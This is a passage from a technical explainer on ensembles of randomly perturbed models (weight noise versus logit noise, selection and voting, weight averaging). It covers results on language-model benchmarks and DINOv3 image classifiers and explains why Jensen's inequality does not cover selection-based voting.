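They used a scale of 0.001 in most of their experiments, where the approximation is good. RandOpt also uses 0.002 and 0.003, where it is worse. Gan and Isola measured how common good copies are at 0.005, where the approximation misses most of the changes, so the analysis barely applies to those measurements.

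A linear effect also does not rule out expertise. J(x) depends on the input, so the same weight noise could raise the correct token's logit on many different questions. The logit-noise experiment is better evidence against expertise, because it adds the same numbers to the logits for every question and still gives similar gains.

The formula shows that the gains cannot come from averaging logits. The noise ε averages to zero, so the mean of the perturbed logits over many unselected copies is approximately the original logits, and its top token would usually be the original model's answer.

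### Averaging the weights

Averaging the weights of the selected copies, instead of voting over their answers, removes nearly all of the gain. The averaged model, sometimes called a "model soup", scored 62.0% on MATH-500, below the original model's 63.3%. Voting over the answers of 50 copies chosen from the same number of candidates scored 74.7%.

Averaging the copies mostly cancels their noise. If 50 noise vectors point in unrelated directions, their mean is only 1/√50, or 14%, as long as one of them. Dufour and colleagues found that the 50 selected vectors on Countdown were as close to perpendicular to each other as random vectors are. The averaged model is therefore very close to the original, which is consistent with their accuracies differing by at most 2 points on six of the seven tasks.

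In the earlier example of a network that multiplies its input by two weights, averaging the weights of two perfect networks produced a bad one. Here averaging is harmless because all the copies are near the same starting point, but it removes the variety that makes the vote useful.

### Image classifiers

Dufour and colleagues also tested both kinds of noise on DINOv3, an image network with 6.7 billion weights. DINOv3 turns an image into a list of features, and a linear classifier predicts the class from those features. For weight noise, they perturbed copies of the network, fitted a new classifier to each, selected the ten that did best on labelled images, and combined their predictions by vote. For logit noise, they kept one classifier and perturbed only its logits.

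| Test | Original accuracy | Weight noise | Logit noise | Class-frequency correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.4% | 0.0 | −0.2 | – |
| Satellite images, worst region | 35.1% | +1.0 | +6.2 | +3.7 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 78.9% | +0.3 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

Weight noise added at most one point, even though each copy had a classifier fitted to its own features. Logit noise helped on the two datasets where the test images differ from the training images.

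The last column, which shows a correction that uses no random noise, suggests why. The correction adds the log of the ratio of a class's true frequency to its predicted frequency to that class's logit. If a class makes up 20% of the labelled images but only 10% of the predictions, its logit rises by log 2, or 0.69. The correction matched logit noise on Waterbirds and gave more than half of logit noise's gain on the satellite images. Much of the benefit of logit noise here therefore comes from finding a better balance between the classes by trial and error.

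### Why Jensen's inequality does not cover these methods

Jensen's inequality applies to a plain average over weight noise, just as it does to an average over masks. PEP, a 2020 method that Gan and Isola name as the closest to their RandOpt, uses such an average. It averages the predictions of randomly perturbed copies of a model and tunes only the size of the noise. The argument doesn't cover RandOpt or its logit version, because they add selection and voting.

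The inequality applies to a vote if each member's answer counts as a prediction with probability 1. The vote shares are then an average of predictions, so their Brier score cannot be higher than the members' average. But classification error is not convex, so the inequality does not limit how often the answer with the most votes is wrong. The only general guarantee for the vote's accuracy is that it errs at most twice as often as its members.

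What more votes do guarantee is a stable answer. Suppose unselected copies give the most common answer with a probability at least γ higher than any other, and there are A possible answers. Dufour and colleagues prove that a vote of K such copies returns the most common answer with a probability of at least

$$1 - (A-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}.$$

With five possible answers, a lead of 0.4 and 50 copies, this is 93%. The result holds whether the most common answer is right or wrong.

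Selection changes which copies are in the ensemble. Jensen's inequality still holds for any 50 selected copies if their probabilities are averaged, but it only compares the average with those 50 copies, so it cannot show that they are better than 50 random copies or the original model. Any such improvement comes from the labels of the 200 selection examples, which a mask average never uses. Selection can also replace a correct majority with a wrong one if the selected copies did well only by luck.

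The theorem that each extra member helps in expectation also does not apply when copies are added in order of their selection scores. It requires members whose order does not matter, but the 51st-best copy is likely to be worse than the first 50. In Gan and Isola's tests on Countdown, the best fraction of copies to keep fell as the number of candidates grew.
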